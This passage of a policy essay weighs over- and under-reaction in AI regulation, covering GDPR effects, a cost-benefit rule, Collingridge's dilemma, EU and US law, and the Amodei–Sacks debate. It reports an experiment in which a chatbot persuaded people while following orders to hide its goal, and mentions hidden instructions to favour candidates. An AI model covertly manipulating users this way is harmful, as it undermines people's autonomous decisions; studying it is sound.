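Rules may even strengthen the companies lawmakers wanted to restrain. The European Union began enforcing its data protection law, the GDPR, in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by the economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, found that within a week, websites were using 15% fewer outside suppliers of services such as advertising for their European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than Google or Facebook, so the market became 17% more concentrated. Across all services, the effect had disappeared by the end of the year,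 but it lasted in advertising.

### What underreaction costs

Underreaction is harder to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened if the same country had acted earlier. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* gives smoking as an example. Research and argument about lung cancer went on for more than 40 years, from the 1940s to the 1980s, before governments used what scientists knew to protect the public.

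The main harm from underestimating AI's risks would be a dependence that is hard to undo. If a ministry replaced its benefits staff with one company's system and later changed its mind, it would have to find people who still knew the work, or train new ones while claimants waited. A parliament can usually repeal a bad law faster than that, but restrictions can also outlast the reasons for them, as the Comics Code did, surviving until 2011.

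### A rule for weighing them

A simple rule is that a measure is worth taking if:

p × L × s > C

- p is the probability that the danger is real.
- L is the loss if it is real and nobody acts.
- s is the share of that loss the measure would avoid.
- C is the cost of the measure, including any harm it causes.

In an invented example, a loss of 100 has a 10% chance of happening, and a measure would prevent 20% of the loss. The measure's expected benefit is 10% × 100 × 20%, or 2, so it is worth taking if it costs 1. At that cost, it breaks even when the chance of the loss is 5%, so someone who puts the chance at 6% and someone who puts it at 60% should both support it.

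Irreversibility increases L. The loss of 100 might consist of 10 a year for ten years, after which society corrects the problem. If nobody could correct it and it lasted for fifty years, the total would be 500, counting distant years as much as the present. The expected benefit of the same measure would rise to 10, and the measure would break even at a probability of only 1%. Costs also accumulate. A restriction that costs 1 a year would cost 50 over the same fifty years if it were never lifted, which is a good reason to give restrictions an expiry date.

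Nobody has reliable numbers to put into the formula. The history of media doesn't give a reliable starting probability, people don't agree on how much self-government is worth, and nobody knows what share of the loss a measure would avoid until someone tries it. If p could be anywhere from 1% to 30%, L from 50 to 500 and s from 5% to 40%, the expected benefit could be anywhere from 0.025 to 60. The rule is still useful for finding measures so cheap, or so useful for other reasons, that people don't have to agree on the danger first.

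### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting for better numbers is also risky, because a technology is hard to control once its effects are clear. David Collingridge gave this warning in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), but he also pointed out that early on, when society could still change a technology easily, nobody knows what it will do.

One of his examples is the car. In the early twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. The obvious remedy was to tar the roads, which also made driving easier and so encouraged the traffic that later caused much worse problems.

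People may go from not knowing AI's effects to depending on it faster than they did with earlier technologies. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. Amodei points out that in four years AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that institutions set the pace of change, lawmakers have longer than this suggests, though an individual office can still become dependent on AI quickly.

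### Is it better to be safe than sorry?

The precautionary principle is a common answer to the dilemma. In the version governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

The main objection to precaution is that it has risks of its own. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including doing nothing, because every choice carries some risk. For example, after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, Japan shut down its other reactors, electricity prices rose, and people used less heating. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimate that the higher prices caused more deaths than the accident.

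Sunstein's objection defeats the strong version of the precautionary principle, but not the Rio version, which is limited to cost-effective measures. The European Environment Agency also criticises people who count the pros and cons of acting, or of not acting, too narrowly. If C includes the harm a precaution does, the agency's position comes close to the rule above.

One of the most serious risks of precaution about AI is that it may give a government too much power. Weimar Germany brought radio under state control partly because it feared what uncontrolled broadcasts might do, and Hitler inherited the system.

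### Telling people that a chatbot wants to persuade them

Disclosure doesn't restrict anyone's speech, and three recent experiments suggest that it can work. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports an experiment in which 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy while following instructions to hide that it was trying to persuade them. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no notice. A prominent label stating that the chatbot was AI made no real difference (13.1 points). Support rose by only 6.3 points when the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its goal.

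The AI label probably failed because participants didn't need it to know that they had talked to an AI. At least 98% of each group knew, whether or not they had seen a label.

The longer notice revealed both the chatbot's purpose and its orders to conceal it, so the experiment can't show which of the two made people wary. A real campaign would be unlikely to admit to such orders, and a notice that left them out might have less effect. But a warning that revealed neither also worked in two American experiments with 3,208 people. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that people can prompt language models to persuade and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue. These participants changed their opinions 48% less than those who saw no warning, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%.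 The average reduction was about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

Trust in generative AI did not fall significantly, so the warning doesn't seem to have made people reject AI altogether. However, the researchers did not measure whether people became more likely to doubt a chatbot's accurate claims, as Hoes and colleagues' results suggest they might. A notice that appears only when a campaign has told a chatbot to persuade would mostly avoid this problem, since ordinary answers would carry no warning. But the campaign would have to disclose those instructions honestly, so somebody would have to check them. A general warning does not depend on the campaign's honesty, though people may stop noticing it after seeing it many times.

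Disclosure also affects how people see the campaign. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, described possible campaign contacts to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. Participants found a contact less acceptable, and thought worse of the organisation behind it, if it openly aimed to persuade them or if a chatbot made it instead of a person. Honest campaigns might therefore use fewer persuasive chatbots, and dishonest ones would have more reason to hide theirs. A health department giving accurate advice would lose as much approval as a campaign making a misleading case.

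### Access, appeal and exit

Outside researchers need access to companies' data to find out which fears are justified. According to the European Environment Agency, senior health scientists warned about leaded petrol in 1925, but the industry kept a near-monopoly on research into it until the 1970s. Regulators therefore had little independent evidence to challenge the industry. AI companies now hold most of the evidence on how people rely on chatbots. Independent studies could calm a needless fear if that reliance is harmless, or give an early warning if it isn't.

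The main risk of giving researchers access to companies' data is to privacy. A University of Cambridge researcher built the quiz app that supplied Cambridge Analytica with Facebook data. Companies should therefore give access only to researchers whom a regulator has vetted, and only on secure systems. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to let vetted researchers study their data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

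A right of appeal helps anyone a computer has misjudged, whether or not AI dominates society. Under the GDPR, people can contest important decisions that a computer makes alone and ask for a human to step in. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Otherwise a company could avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. But individual appeals aren't enough. In Robodebt, the department lost cases and kept using the same method on everyone else. Agencies should therefore have to publish rulings against them and apply those rulings to everyone in the same position. This would reduce the savings from automation, but some of those savings come from leaving mistakes uncorrected.

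Easier switching can also help people who don't fear AI. From November 2003, Americans could keep their mobile numbers when they changed phone companies. Minjung Park's *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability* (2011) found that prices then fell by about 7% for plans with the most minutes and 1% for those with the fewest. Even customers who stayed could benefit, because their company knew they could leave.

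Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud companies to help customers move to a rival, and it bans switching fees from January 2027. Businesses that build on an AI model need a similar rule covering their data and customised tools. A public office also needs staff who can do the work during a switch. Keeping them is expensive, so it makes most sense where a failure would do the most harm. These measures help only if there is a good rival to switch to.

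### What the law requires now

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine practices that the EU's main AI law prohibits. They include harmful manipulation and deception, which have been illegal since February 2025. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban on manipulation is meant to preserve people's ability to make autonomous decisions. But the ban applies only to manipulation likely to cause significant harm, which the European Commission's *Recital 29* page describes as mainly harm to health or financial interests. A chatbot that secretly changes somebody's vote may harm neither. A court might read the wording to include political harm, but neither campaigns nor voters can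 be sure of that.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the law has also required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of turnover. This kind of label made no difference in the British experiment, although labels may be more useful for deepfakes, which people can mistake for real recordings. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) adds that the people most responsible for fraud and impersonation are the least likely to label anything. A separate EU law makes political advertisers name their sponsors, but it doesn't cover chatbots, so EU law doesn't clearly require a campaign to reveal that its chatbot is trying to persuade people.

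Europe's stricter rules for AI in areas such as recruitment, credit and policing won't apply until December 2027. According to Legal 500, companies can keep using systems introduced before then without following these rules unless the design changes significantly, though public authorities face tighter conditions. This is an example of Collingridge's dilemma, because lawmakers gain time to prepare standards while businesses come to depend on systems that the standards may never cover.

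The United States has no comparable federal law. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the government relies instead on laws written for other purposes. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. The security concern may have been sound, but a government that can impose and lift such restrictions at will comes close, in Pettit's terms, to dominating the company. A less scrupulous president could use the same power to punish a critic.

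Some states have gone further. Since 2019 California has banned people from using a bot to influence a vote or a sale while hiding that it is a bot. Like Article 50, this law deals with whether people know the speaker is artificial rather than with what the bot is designed to achieve. American free speech law makes outright bans difficult, and in 2025 a federal judge struck down a Californian law against deceptive election deepfakes.

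### Amodei and Sacks

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for the most advanced AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists its main parts:

- risk assessments before companies train or use advanced models
- independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models
- independent evaluators inside the companies
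- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps develop its successor
- safety thresholds that companies must meet before they go further.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Sacks argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of such rules but makers of small custom models can't. For example, if compliance cost $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.01% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend half.

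Amodei does have a stake in the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow down, and was preparing to go public. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company's head of federal affairs confirming that Anthropic had drafted a bill and shared it with a few congressional offices.

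Reassurance can also serve the interests of those who offer it. Sacks co-founded a venture capital firm, and such firms invest in the kind of start-ups he wants to protect from regulation. The makers of leaded petrol told the public that "normal" levels of lead in the blood were natural and therefore safe. They profited from this claim, but it was wrong because lead is poisonous. Likewise, whether Amodei or Sacks is right depends on what the rules would do.

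Parts of Amodei's plan are hard to explain as pure self-interest. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that companies should remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules. A company that wanted only protection would probably ask for the opposite. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, though that is a small sacrifice for a company in the lead.

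Sacks's point about fixed costs holds regardless of his investments, but it is an argument for exempting small companies, not for having no rules. He partly accepts this. In October he wrote that some ideas in Anthropic's draft bill "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He objected that the bill counted any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier model. If reaching that line cost $20 million today and the price halved every year, it would cost about $600,000 in five years, and many start-ups would cross it. Lawmakers could raise the line over time or exempt companies with low revenue. Either change might leave a gap, because small models can be dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download and modify, as VandeHei and Allen note.

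Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that strict European rules of this kind start on 9 December 2026. Liability gives companies a good reason to prevent injuries that a victim can trace to a product. It works poorly for structural risks, because citizens who had slowly lost influence over their government would find it very hard to prove which product was responsible. Amodei wants both liability and regulation.

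Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Mowshowitz supports independent audits but doubts that the risk reports would constrain companies, which could easily write them to satisfy the law without changing what they do.

The plan mainly addresses accidents and misuse, so it would do little for a hotel owner who disappears from an assistant's recommendations or a claimant whose case a computer has decided wrongly. The evaluators inside the companies could also help against domination by looking for hidden instructions to favour a candidate or a customer, which users cannot see. For that to work, they would have to be free to publish their findings, and neither the company nor the president should be able to dismiss them for it.
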